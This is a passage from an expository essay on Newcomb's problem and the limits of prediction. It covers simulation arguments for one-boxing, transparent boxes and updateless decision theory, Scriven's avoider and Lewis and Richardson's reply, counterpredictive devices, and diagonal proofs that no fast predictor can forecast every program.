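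If the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, Neal takes one box for the reason given above. He assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious and cannot tell that it is a simulation. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, and he considers it an open question whether a rougher copy would predict well enough. Many people find one-boxing obviously right when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only simulation could achieve such accuracy, CDT also recommends one box in those cases, so the intuition doesn't favour EDT over CDT.

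His answer changes again if the predictor runs several imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. Suppose there are three, and every instance of the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is just below 1, the real agent occasionally two-boxes and gains the extra $1,000, while a single two-boxing simulation doesn't change the prediction. The best value is *p* ≈ 0.99983, which yields on average about eight cents more than the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing.

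The agent reaches the same value by reasoning from the inside. It has a ¼ chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. It has a ¾ chance of being one of the simulations, but then its vote matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected gain from one-boxing is

−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000,

and it is zero at the same *p*. Eight cents is trivial, but Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the real agent and its simulations are one person who must always choose alike.

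The formula also shows a weakness in the argument for one-boxing. If the agent expects every other instance to two-box, *p* is 0, its own vote cannot change the majority, and one-boxing has an expected cost of $250. Always two-boxing is therefore stable under CDT, although it yields only $1,000. With one simulation, CDT requires one-boxing at any credence above 1/1001 in being the simulation. With three, CDT permits both the best policy and always two-boxing.

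### Objections to the argument

A simulation might not care how much the real agent wins, since it will probably stop existing once the predictor has its answer and will never spend the money. Neal accepts that an agent with this indifference should choose as if it were real, in which case CDT recommends taking both boxes. He finds the indifference bizarre, because the simulation has almost the same thoughts as the real agent and is never sure that it isn't the real one. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, because someone who cares only about themselves, and not about people who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their future self.

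The argument works even if the agent, when simulated, cares only slightly about the real agent's money. At a credence of ½ that it is the simulation, it only has to value a dollar for the real agent at more than a thousandth of what it values a dollar for itself when it is real. Whether a program meets this condition depends on how its goal is written. If the goal is to maximize the money in a particular bank account, the simulated and real runs share that goal. If the goal is instead a reward delivered to whichever run is executing, their goals differ, and the simulated run has no reason to get the box filled.

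Another objection is that the agent may be able to tell the simulation from reality. Suppose the real table has a scratch that the simulated one lacks. An agent that notices could one-box when there is no scratch and two-box when there is, and leave with $1,001,000. But then the predictor would be wrong about that agent. A predictor with a good record against agents that look for such clues must be hiding them well, so its record is evidence that the agent can't tell the difference. This reply is weaker if past agents never looked for clues, because the predictor could then have succeeded with a crude simulation.

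Cooper and colleagues go further and let the agent identify with things whose observations differ from its own. In their example, twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear differently coloured shoes. If each twin gives no credence to being the one in the other shoes, CDT can't support the best advance policy, even though the colour doesn't affect how either twin reasons. Neal considers a version of the objection based on consciousness. If simulated people have no experiences, anyone who has experiences knows that she is real, and Neal thinks she should treat the predictor as if it relied on statistics. A deterministic program can use this point only if its input differs between the simulation and reality.

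The hardest case for the argument is a predictor that never runs the agent but proves from the agent's code that it one-boxes. A commenter on Aaronson's post made a similar objection about people, that predicting one choice might require modelling only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that an agent can base its choice on anything about itself. His narrator counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", a string of childhood memories, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Anyone who can reliably predict such a choice must be able to predict everything it might depend on.

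This shows that some agents, but not necessarily all, are hard to predict without something close to a full simulation. The same commenter pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person accepted it. Aaronson can still count whatever predicts the agent as a copy of it, because he defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour. Cooper and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent might identify with an accurate prediction even if nobody has run a simulation, because the two behave alike. But this is a different argument from saying that the agent can't tell whether it is being simulated. If the prediction is a short proof, it contains no deliberation that the agent could mistake for its own, so the agent can't be uncertain in the ordinary sense about whether it is the proof. The prediction still depends on what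 the agent's code does, which is the basis of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for one-boxing.

### When both boxes are transparent

In another version of the problem, the agent can see into both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines this version so that the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent would take one box *on seeing the million*.

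The wording matters because the agent can now respond to what it sees. Suppose the predictor tried instead to forecast what the agent will actually do, and met an agent that takes both boxes if the million is there and one box if it isn't. As Neal notes, no forecast could be right about this agent, since filling the box makes it two-box and leaving the box empty makes it one-box. Asking only about the full box avoids the difficulty. An agent has four possible policies, and a perfect predictor produces these results:

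| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | full | $1,000,000 |
| takes one | takes both | full | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes one | empty | $0 |
| takes both | takes both | empty | $1,000 |

Suppose an agent is certain that it is not a simulation, sees a full box, and updates on what it sees. It gives the million a probability of 1 whichever action it considers, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes, because its choice is no evidence about the contents of a box it can see into. But the predictor knows that an agent that reasons this way would take both boxes if it saw a full one, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

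An agent that chooses a policy beforehand picks a row of the table in which it takes only one box on seeing the million. The top two rows tie only because the predictor is perfect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, always taking one box averages $990,000. Taking both only when the box is empty averages $990,010, and always taking both averages $11,000.

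MacDermott et al. use causal diagrams to separate two features of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. An agent following the theory considers what would follow from the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, and it calculates expected utility without conditioning on what it has observed. The second feature produces one-boxing here. MacDermott et al. point out that a CDT agent that chose a policy without conditioning on observations would also take one box.

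The possibility of being simulated can also give an agent a reason to take one box when it sees the million. To find out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, a simulating predictor shows its simulation a full box, so an agent that sees the million can't conclude that the million is real. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes, the real agent never sees a full box, so an instance that sees one must be the simulation and would do better to take only that box. If its policy is to take one box when it sees the million and both when it does not, the simulation and the real agent both see a full box, and each possibility has a credence of ½. One-boxing then gains ½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000. (The gain is $999,000 if the agent is the simulation, because a real agent who found an empty box would still get $1,000.) Under CDT, taking one box on seeing the million is therefore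 stable, while taking both is not. An agent that updates on what it sees will take both boxes only if it is confident that it is the real one, or if the predictor doesn't use simulation.

### Choosing without updating

UDT, the theory that Dai applied to the driver in 2009, recommends one-boxing with transparent boxes without requiring the agent to reason about which instance it is. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, LessWrong user AlephNeil contrasts UDT with the usual procedure, in which an agent starts with prior probabilities, revises them based on what it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Under UDT, the agent skips the revision and compares policies by their expected utility under the prior probabilities. The chosen policy can still assign different actions to different observations, but the agent does not use its observations to rule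 out possibilities.

AlephNeil illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her once they arrive. Being left in the desert is worth 0 to him, reaching town is worth 10, and paying costs 1. Once he is in town, refusing is worth 10 and paying is worth 9, so a traveller who updates on having arrived refuses. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind. A policy of paying is therefore worth 9, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.

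The obvious objection to UDT is that it requires an agent to leave behind $1,000 it can see, which benefits nobody when the million is also in plain view. Supporters of UDT reply that, with a reliable predictor, almost all agents who see a full box are ones who would leave the $1,000. This explains why it is good to be such an agent, but not what the agent gains by leaving the money once the box is full. Defenders of CDT say it gains nothing.

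The disadvantage is clearer in the counterfactual mugging, which AlephNeil lists among the problems where an agent following UDT pays. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. But an agent following UDT still pays the $100 after seeing the coin land tails, even though it knows that it will never receive the $10,000.

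AlephNeil defends this with strong philosophical claims, including that there is no objective present moment and no difference in principle between a person and a functionally identical automaton. On this view, the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice are one decision made at two places, like the driver's. People who reject these claims can still accept UDT as advice for someone who writes an agent's code before the agent meets any predictor, because the programmer is already choosing a policy. How good the advice is depends on the programmer's prior probabilities. If the programmer was wrong to think that a reliable predictor would fill the boxes, the agent gives up $1,000 and gains nothing.

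## The predictor and the avoider: can each finish computing the other?

With transparent boxes, an agent can learn the forecast by looking and then falsify it. In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that an agent could falsify a forecast without seeing it, by repeating the predictor's calculation and acting against the result. He concluded that nobody can predict such an agent, however much they know about it. Critics replied that the predictor and the agent might not both have enough computing steps to finish their calculations.

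### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with predictions that defeat themselves. If an insurer refuses to cover a motorist because it expects him to crash, he may drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. He can infer the prediction from the refusal without being told. Scriven then argued that even without such a clue, someone who merely suspects that others are predicting his behaviour can work out the prediction if he knows what information they have.

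Scriven calls a person *contrapredictive* if proving the predictor wrong matters more to him than which option he gets. Such a person could choose at random, which gives the predictor a 1/*n* chance of guessing right among *n* options, but he does better by working out the prediction and avoiding it. If proving the predictor wrong is worth *u*, choosing at random gives him *u*(1 − 1/*n*) on average and avoiding the prediction gives him *u*, so he gains *u*/*n*.

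The formal argument has a predictor P, who has certain information, and a chooser C. It assumes three conditions:

- C chooses rationally among at least two options and is able to carry out any of them.
- C gains more by surprising P than C could lose by taking the worst option instead of the best. If C's two options are worth $3 and $5 when P predicts them, a surprise must add more than $2.
- C knows what information P has and can calculate everything it implies about C's choice before having to choose.

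Suppose P's information correctly implies that C will choose a certain option. P is rational and therefore predicts that option. By the third condition C knows this, and by the second C chooses something else. The implied prediction is then false, contradicting the assumption. Scriven concludes that P's information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

A third person watching both could predict that C will not do what P predicts. Scriven answers that this is not very informative when C has many options, and that C can try to defeat the observer as well. He concedes that the number of predictors C can defeat at once is one less than the number of options. With two options, C cannot prove two predictors wrong if they disagree.

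Another objection is that someone who knew everything about C would make a prediction that C was unable to defy. Scriven proposes an experiment in which someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient predictor would have announced, so the chance that none of ten guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that he can defy an announced prediction. But the proof also requires him to calculate an unannounced prediction in time, which the experiment doesn't test.

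Despite the title of his paper, Scriven applied the argument to computers too, since a programmer can easily give a machine the required motive. He thought the argument was compatible with determinism, because exact laws might still govern the choice and an observer could explain it afterwards. In his view, the argument shows only that determinism does not guarantee that someone can predict everything in advance.

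### The Compatibility Premise

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied to Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), which calls the two parties the *predictor* and the *avoider*. They agree with Scriven that the predictor gains nothing by working out a prediction and then reversing it, because the avoider duplicates whatever prediction the predictor finally settles on. Their criticism concerns how much calculation each side can do.

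The predictor's failure shows that the avoider is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor has perfect information, makes no errors and has enough steps to finish. Otherwise it shows only that this predictor was not good enough. The avoider also needs enough steps to work out what to avoid. But the number of steps each needs depends on how many the other uses. Scriven's proof therefore needs an unstated assumption, which Lewis and Richardson call the *Compatibility Premise*. The premise is that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough steps to finish at the same time, given how many the other has.

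An example with invented numbers shows how this premise can fail. Let *P* be the number of steps available to the predictor and *A* the number available to the avoider. Suppose the predictor needs 2*A* + 10 steps, because it spends two steps on simulating each of the avoider's and ten on setting up. Suppose the avoider needs *P* + 10. Both finish only if

*P* ≥ 2*A* + 10 and *A* ≥ *P* + 10.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives *A* ≥ 2*A* + 20, so *A* would have to be −20 or less. Since the number of steps cannot be negative, no pair of numbers satisfies both conditions.

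| Predictor has | Avoider has | Predictor needs | Avoider needs | Who finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 100 | 210 | 220 | only the predictor |
| 210 | 220 | 450 | 220 | only the avoider |
| 150 | 100 | 210 | 160 | neither |

If only the predictor finishes computing the other, it succeeds, because the avoider never learns the prediction and cannot act against it. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess, and the avoider can work out the guess and do something else. If neither finishes, the predictor may still be right by luck.

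Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race in which the weapons each country needs depend on how many the other has. The Compatibility Premise corresponds to assuming that some pair of stockpiles would satisfy both countries. In the example, no pair of step counts satisfies both the predictor and the avoider. If the avoider has 100 steps, the predictor needs 210, but then the avoider needs 220, so the predictor needs 450, and so on.

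Both could finish with other numbers. If each side could work out the other's result in half as many steps as the other has, plus ten, then 20 steps each would be enough. But then the predictor would correctly calculate the avoider's choice, and the avoider would correctly calculate the prediction and choose something else. For deterministic programs that calculate without error, this is a contradiction, so the two cannot both have such shortcuts against each other. Lewis and Richardson are more cautious: they see no reason to accept the premise, and consider the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion a convincing reason to reject it.

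They think the premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation to finish" is ambiguous. In the example, a predictor with 2*A* + 10 steps can finish against any given avoider, and an avoider with *P* + 10 steps can finish against any given predictor, but this does not imply that the two can finish *against each other*.

Part of Scriven's result survives, namely that for every predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that there is a single avoider that no predictor can predict, but his argument doesn't establish this without the Compatibility Premise. His comparison with Gödel's theorem arguably fits the weaker result better. Gödel showed that every strengthening of certain formal systems still leaves some statement unprovable. Scriven says similarly that each increase in knowledge makes new predictions possible but leaves others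 impossible.

### An avoider without a limit

Scriven could respond by giving the avoider no limit. The avoider would postpone its choice until it had either duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor could not finish. In the example, it would use 220 steps against a predictor with 210, and 1,000,010 against a predictor with a million, so no finite number of steps would be enough to predict it.

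Lewis and Richardson agree that such an avoider would be unpredictable in principle, but they deny that such an avoider is possible in principle. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either one finished calculating and stopped, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever stops. An unlimited avoider must therefore be capable of endless calculation, not just of any finite amount, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that anything could calculate endlessly.

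This part of their reply is less persuasive for programs than for people. A programmer can easily write an avoider with no step limit, although any real computer will eventually stop. But if that avoider is run against a simulator that also has no limit, both programs run forever. The avoider then never chooses, so the simulator hasn't failed to predict anything. Scriven's third condition rules this case out anyway, because it requires C to finish calculating before the time for choosing.

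### When the predictor has to reveal its prediction

According to Scriven, Karl Popper was concerned with the limits of a computer that is part of the physical world, and Donald MacKay with whether people can believe predictions of their own choices. The statistician I. J. Good, like Lewis and Richardson, focused on calculation, and published a paper on free will and the speed of computation in 1971. If the predictor and the avoider each keep recalculating the other's next move, the outcome depends on which is faster when time runs out.

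A predictor could win such a race by waiting until the avoider no longer had time to react. Its forecast would be correct, but so late that it hardly counts as a forecast. The predictor can't do this if it must commit to a forecast well before the act and reveal it.

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) examines this version by imagining a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will turn on, the box turns on the other one. Ismael calls this a *counterpredictive device*. It needs no free will or intelligence, and almost anyone could build one. The puzzle is what would happen if a "Laplacean intelligence" encountered the device. The name comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a mind that knew the position and motion of everything in a deterministic world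 could calculate that world's entire future.

Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green. If the predictor feeds in *p*, the box lights 1 − *p*. The prediction is correct only if *p* = 1 − *p*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Extra computing power does not help, because the predictor gives its answer to the box, which then needs only a few steps however long the predictor took. In Lewis and Richardson's version, by contrast, a predictor with more steps could finish before the avoider learned the answer.

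Ismael explains that to predict the light, the predictor first has to predict its own prediction. Once it has done so, it has a reason to change the prediction, and then to change it again. But if it knows that someone else will feed in "red", it can correctly forecast green.

### Predictors inside and outside the system

An *embedded* predictor is part of the system whose future it predicts, so its prediction can affect what happens. An *external* predictor is outside the system and has no effect on it. In 2010, Rummens and a co-author proposed an account of the paradox of predictability based on this difference. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens 2022) defends that account against a rival that traces the paradox to undecidability.

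Suppose an embedded predictor announces "red" whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. An external predictor that knows this can calculate that the embedded predictor will announce "red" and that the box will light green. The embedded predictor may also be able to calculate this. Rummens points out that it could store the correct prediction in its memory, which is itself physical. It cannot reveal that prediction to the box without making it false. Being part of the physical world is therefore not enough to prevent a correct prediction.

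The distinction also shows a problem in Scriven's proof. If C is deterministic and the information about the whole situation is complete, that information implies what C will do, whether or not P can use it. But Scriven's contradiction requires P to actually make the prediction and C to duplicate it, and P may run out of steps before it finishes deriving the prediction. Scriven could therefore conclude that P cannot make a correct prediction under his conditions, but not that the information doesn't imply one.

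Rummens admits that the idea of an external predictor is not very well defined, because it is unclear what powers something outside the universe would have, and suggests that it may be best to abandon the idea. The idea is clearer for programs. A third program that simulates both the predictor and the avoider counts as external if neither of them receives or calculates its output. In the table's second row, where the predictor has 210 steps and the avoider 220, a third program with enough steps could run both and determine what each does. If the avoider could also calculate the third program's output, it could try to defeat that program like any other predictor.

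### Why an embedded predictor cannot foresee everything

Ismael denies that a predictor inside a deterministic universe could have all the information it needs to calculate the future, even though the past state and the laws together determine it. In Newtonian physics, the predictor cannot infer what happens next from a list of past events unless it also knows that the list is complete, because an object missing from the list could exert a force and change the outcome. In special relativity, influences can arrive before the predicted event from regions whose light had not yet reached the predictor when it made its forecast. In a commentary on Ismael, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller similarly explain that a predictor at a particular place can learn only about things that have already affected its senses or instruments.

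Still, a box with two lights might be well shielded from outside influences, so predicting it shouldn't require knowledge of the whole universe. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, raises a similar objection to explanations based on inexact measurement. The device might operate before the errors have time to grow, or its lever might work anywhere within a wide range. Ismael can answer with the other half of her explanation, that any calculation of the light has to go through the predictor's own output. But this shows only that the predictor must fail, not what it would be unable to know or calculate.

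Dorst thinks Ismael's explanation is inadequate and looks for a better one in the nature of physical laws. On the view Dorst favours, laws summarise everything that happens in the universe, including the future. The box's behaviour therefore helps determine what the laws are, so a predictor that will meet the box cannot know them beforehand. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think no explanation is necessary, since the situation is logically impossible and there may be nothing more to say. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) also denies that the paradox has any implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems. For programs, the impossibility is clear without settling the dispute about laws, since *p* = 1 − *p* has no solution.

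Ismael applies her reasoning to people who try to predict their own decisions. She discusses Seth Lloyd's argument that people think they are free because, in general, they cannot find out what they will decide with less work than deciding takes. Ismael thinks this limit is irrelevant, because someone with a quick way to predict their own decision could still act against the result. That is true of an agent inclined to defy predictions, but most agents have no wish to defy their own. An agent that would go along with a correct forecast of its choice could learn the forecast early without changing the choice, but whether it can learn it early still depends on how many steps the forecast takes.

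## A program that predicts itself: why no shortcut works for every agent

An agent cannot forecast its choice by running its own code to the end before it chooses. Suppose the agent acts after *N* steps. Simulating all *N* steps takes at least *N* steps, and the agent then needs at least one more to act. *N* would therefore have to be at least *N* + 1, which is impossible for a finite number.

The simulated copy has the same code as the agent, so it also begins by simulating itself, and so does the copy inside that one. In this regress, every copy waits for the copy inside it to finish, so the agent never acts.

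A time limit ends the regress but gives the agent no forecast. Suppose the agent's code is "simulate yourself for 1,000 steps, and take one box if the simulation has not finished". After 1,000 steps the simulated copy is still running its own simulation, so the agent always reaches the limit and takes one box.

The regress rules out only complete self-simulation. Many agents can still forecast their choices by a quicker method, such as a formula or a short proof, but a simple argument shows that no quick method works for every agent.

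### The bound and its proof

Consider programs that take no input and return either "one box" or "two boxes". Fix a limit of *T* steps. Suppose someone claims to have a predictor P with two properties:

- Given the code of any program that decides within *T* steps, P correctly forecasts what it will choose.
- P always answers in clearly fewer than *T* steps, whatever code it receives.

We can refute the claim with a program D that writes out its own code, runs P on that code, and returns the opposite of P's answer.

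Let *c* be the number of steps D needs for everything except running P. If P always answers within *T* − *c* steps, D decides within *T* steps, so P's forecast about D should be correct. But D returns the opposite of the forecast. So no predictor can have both properties if "clearly fewer" means at least *c* fewer.

For example, let *T* be 1,000,000 and *c* be 60,000. If P always answers within 900,000 steps, D finishes within 960,000 and P is wrong about D. If P sometimes needs 990,000 steps, D may need 1,050,000 and miss the limit. P could then be wrong about D and still be right about every program that decides in time.

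D is a version of Scriven's avoider. Lewis and Richardson replied to Scriven that the predictor and the avoider need not both have enough steps to finish. Their objection doesn't apply here, because the assumption that P is fast guarantees that both have enough.

A slower predictor can be right about every program in the class. It runs the program for *T* steps and reports the result.

### How a program can contain its own description

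It may seem impossible for D to write out its own code. If the code contained a complete copy of itself, it would have to be longer than itself. The solution is for the code to contain a recipe for the copy, as this English instruction does:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the instruction itself. D can use the same method. It stores a text that lists all its other instructions, including those of P. It prints the text once as instructions and once as stored data, and the two copies together make up its full code. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a programmer can give any program access to its own code in this way.

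Writing out the code takes a number of steps roughly proportional to its length, and those steps make up most of *c*. Since D contains P, a longer predictor makes *c* larger.

For a fixed *T*, the proof excludes only predictors whose code is short enough to copy within the limit. P could instead be a huge table that lists the choice of every program up to a certain length. It could look up an answer in very few steps, but D would have to copy the whole table, which would make D too long to appear in it. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by letting the limit grow with the length of the input, so that no finite table covers every case.

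Simulation also requires extra steps, called overhead. A simulator has to read each instruction, work out its effect and update a record of the simulated program's memory, so it usually takes several steps to simulate one. If it takes five, predicting by simulation takes about 5*T* steps. The proof rules out general predictors that need slightly fewer than *T* steps, but it does not settle whether some method needs fewer steps than simulation.

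### The halting problem and the time hierarchy

Alan Turing used the same kind of construction in 1936, without a time limit. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then one could write a program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about this program, so no program solves the halting problem, however many steps it takes. When the agent is limited to *T* steps, however, a predictor that can take enough steps succeeds.

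Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns added the limit in 1965. Their *time hierarchy theorem* shows that programs with sufficiently more steps can solve problems that no program can solve with fewer. The physicist Seth Lloyd applies their proof to decisions. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, numbers all possible "deciders", which are programs that answer yes-or-no questions, and numbers the questions as well. A decider that has not answered within its limit counts as answering "no". The beginning of the resulting table might look like this:

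| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Diagonal reversed | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal. It differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on, which means no decider gives exactly these answers within the limit. But a program that could work out any entry of the table within the limit could also produce the bottom row within the limit (ignoring the few extra steps), and would then be one of the deciders. So every general method for working out the entries must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. A decider doesn't need to write out its own code here, because question *k* gives decider *k* its own number.

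Lloyd notes that Hartmanis and Stearns could compute the reversed diagonal in about *T*² steps. Later work reduced this to about *T* × log *T*. The program takes more than *T* steps because it has to run every decider from its description.

### Lloyd's explanation of why people feel free

Lloyd uses these results to support the view, which Ismael criticised, that people feel free because they generally can't foresee their own decisions. To apply the results to people, he assumes that brains obey physical laws that a computer could simulate in principle. Random events in the brain would not change the conclusion, because the proofs also cover programs that use chance, and Lloyd thinks chance adds randomness to a decision but no freedom.

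He proposes a test in which a decider asks itself four questions. Does it make decisions? Does it reason in a way that a computer could simulate? Can it model its own behaviour, at least partly? Can it predict its own decisions beforehand? Anything that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and can't model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could meet the criteria, since it allocates memory to its own operation as well as to apps.

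Lloyd's proof shows that a general method must take longer than the decider for *some* decisions. He also writes that forecasting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, and that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying, but neither claim follows from the proof. His own anecdote is a counterexample. For years he studied the menu at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, felt that he might choose anything, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order without simulating his brain, and he could have used the same evidence to predict it himself.

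### Gijsbers and the source of unpredictability

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox of predictability to the halting problem. Rummens and his co-author had argued that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the world it predicts and the prediction reaches the agent. As Takács describes it in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers's objection is that even a predictor outside the universe has to use some method to calculate the future. If that method can also run inside the universe, a device there can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor then fails even though it never revealed its prediction.

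Rummens replies in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that this cannot be the source of every case. The box that lights red when someone predicts green involves no undecidable question, since an outside observer can calculate what will happen. This holds even if the embedded predictor picks an answer by a pseudo-random procedure or gives no answer. He also considers Gijsbers's example artificial, because the device cannot detect whether an outside predictor exists. Its output therefore contradicts the prediction only by accident, and it can't adapt if the predictor changes its method.

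Gijsbers's example supports Scriven's point that keeping a prediction secret may not protect it. But the halting problem concerns processes without a deadline. An outside simulator with enough steps can always find out which light will be on at noon, by running the simulation until then. Lloyd recognised that uncomputability may not matter for decisions with a deadline, so he turned to the time hierarchy.

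Takács concludes that no physical agent can predict its own decisions. In the argument, adapted from MacKay, Peter's computer calculates what he will do and shows him the result. Reading it changes his brain state, so the calculation is out of date. But a changed brain state need not lead to a different decision. A correct prediction is impossible only if Peter, like Ismael's box, would do the opposite of whatever the computer predicted.

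### Agents that the bound doesn't cover

The bound means that every fast predictor gets some program wrong. However, no single program defeats every fast predictor. D, for example, is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice. If that choice is "two boxes", a predictor that answers "two boxes" for every program is right about D after one step. Someone could also add the correct answer for D to P as a special case, but the modified P would then be defeated by a new program built from it.

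So the bound does not show that any particular agent is hard to predict. The easiest agent to predict is one whose whole code is "return one box". An agent that counts to a billion and then takes whichever option pays more is nearly as easy, because a predictor can skip the counting, as with the CooperateBot that counts to a trillion. The agent could also compare the payoffs first and determine its choice almost a billion steps before it finishes counting.

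A loop can have a shortcut even when the agent's choice depends on the loop's result. Suppose an agent adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000,000 and takes one box if the total is even. Adding them one at a time takes a billion additions. But the sum of the first *n* whole numbers is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which here is 500,000,000 × 1,000,000,001, an even number, so the agent will take one box. The proof takes a few lines and would hardly be longer for a trillion numbers. Not every agent has a shortcut like this, and Lloyd adds that no general method can determine in advance which decisions are predictable.

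Faster hardware lets a predictor finish earlier without using fewer steps. If the agent needs a billion steps and performs a billion per second, it decides in one second. A simulator that uses five steps for each of the agent's steps needs five billion, but at a trillion steps per second it finishes in five milliseconds. The agent could read this forecast and act as it predicts. But if consulting the fast machine is part of how the agent decides, a complete simulation must also include the machine's own work, and the regress returns.

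If a deterministic agent has already faced exactly the same input, a record of that run also gives its choice, and looking it up takes very little time. The agent still had to compute the choice, but it did so in the earlier run. The record is reliable only if having it doesn't affect the choice. An agent that remembers its previous choice has a different input from the first time and might choose differently.

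Finally, a forecast may be only probably right. Lloyd cites work showing that any given forecasting method must fail some of the time, although better methods can fail less and less often. Newcomb's problem can tolerate these failures because it needs a predictor only slightly better than chance. A predictor that does well on the agents it is actually used on may never be used on D. But giving probabilities instead of definite answers doesn't get around the proof, because a programmer can build an agent that calculates those probabilities and takes whichever option has the lower one.

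### Computational irreducibility

The time bound rules out only a single fast method that works for a whole class of programs. A much stronger claim is that some processes have no shortcut at all, not even a method designed for that one process. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced this idea in the 1980s, calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its state after *n* steps with much less work than going through the *n* steps.

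Wolfram's examples are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one above. Suppose a cell becomes black when exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black, and the first row has a single black cell. The black cells then correspond to the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, and we can use a formula to find the colour of any cell in the millionth row without computing the rows in between. Wolfram knew of no such shortcut for another rule, called rule 30. In 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether finding the *n*th cell in the central column always takes at least about *n* steps.

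Such claims are hard to prove because a proof must exclude every method, including methods that depend on undiscovered mathematics. The time hierarchy theorem provides problems that are certainly hard, but most are artificial. One exception is chess on boards of any size, where the number of steps needed to work out who can win grows faster than any fixed power of the board's width. This result applies to the whole family of positions, so particular positions can still be easy.

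If an agent's deliberation were irreducible, neither the agent nor anyone else could find out its choice with much less work than deliberating takes. Lloyd claims this kind of irreducibility for decisions in general, stating that nobody can shortcut them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more modest thesis that if an agent is free to choose, its action cannot *always* be predicted, even with full information and no randomness in its decision procedure. The essay separates this thesis from the older one that "deliberation crowds out prediction".

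### May a deliberating agent assign probabilities to its own options?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, the main defenders of the older thesis, argued that someone deciding whether to do something should not assign a probability to doing it. This thesis does not concern the number of steps. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions of it. In the weak version, a deliberating agent doesn't assign its options a probability of zero or one, and in the strong version it assigns them no probability at all.

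Spohn and Levi both based their arguments on betting. A common way to measure a person's probability for an event is to find the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If the price is $45 for a bet that pays $100, the probability is 45%. Spohn noticed that this method fails when people bet on their own acts. In an example from Rabinowicz, an agent would do A instead of B only for a net gain of more than 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, so the agent buys it and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 gains only 2, so the agent refuses it. The price is two thirds of the payout in both cases, so the agent's willingness to bet does not reveal a probability.

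Rabinowicz objects that the agent should buy the first bet only if it is sure that it would then do A. The weak version of the thesis rules out such certainty about one's own choice, so Spohn's argument for the strong version conflicts with the weak one.

Levi treated the bet and the act as one combined choice. If the agent prefers A to B, it profits by buying a bet on A at any price below the payout and doing A. Its probability of doing A, measured by the price it would pay for the bet, is therefore one. But Levi held that an act the agent is certain not to perform is no longer an option. Only the best act would remain, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi concluded that the agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between.

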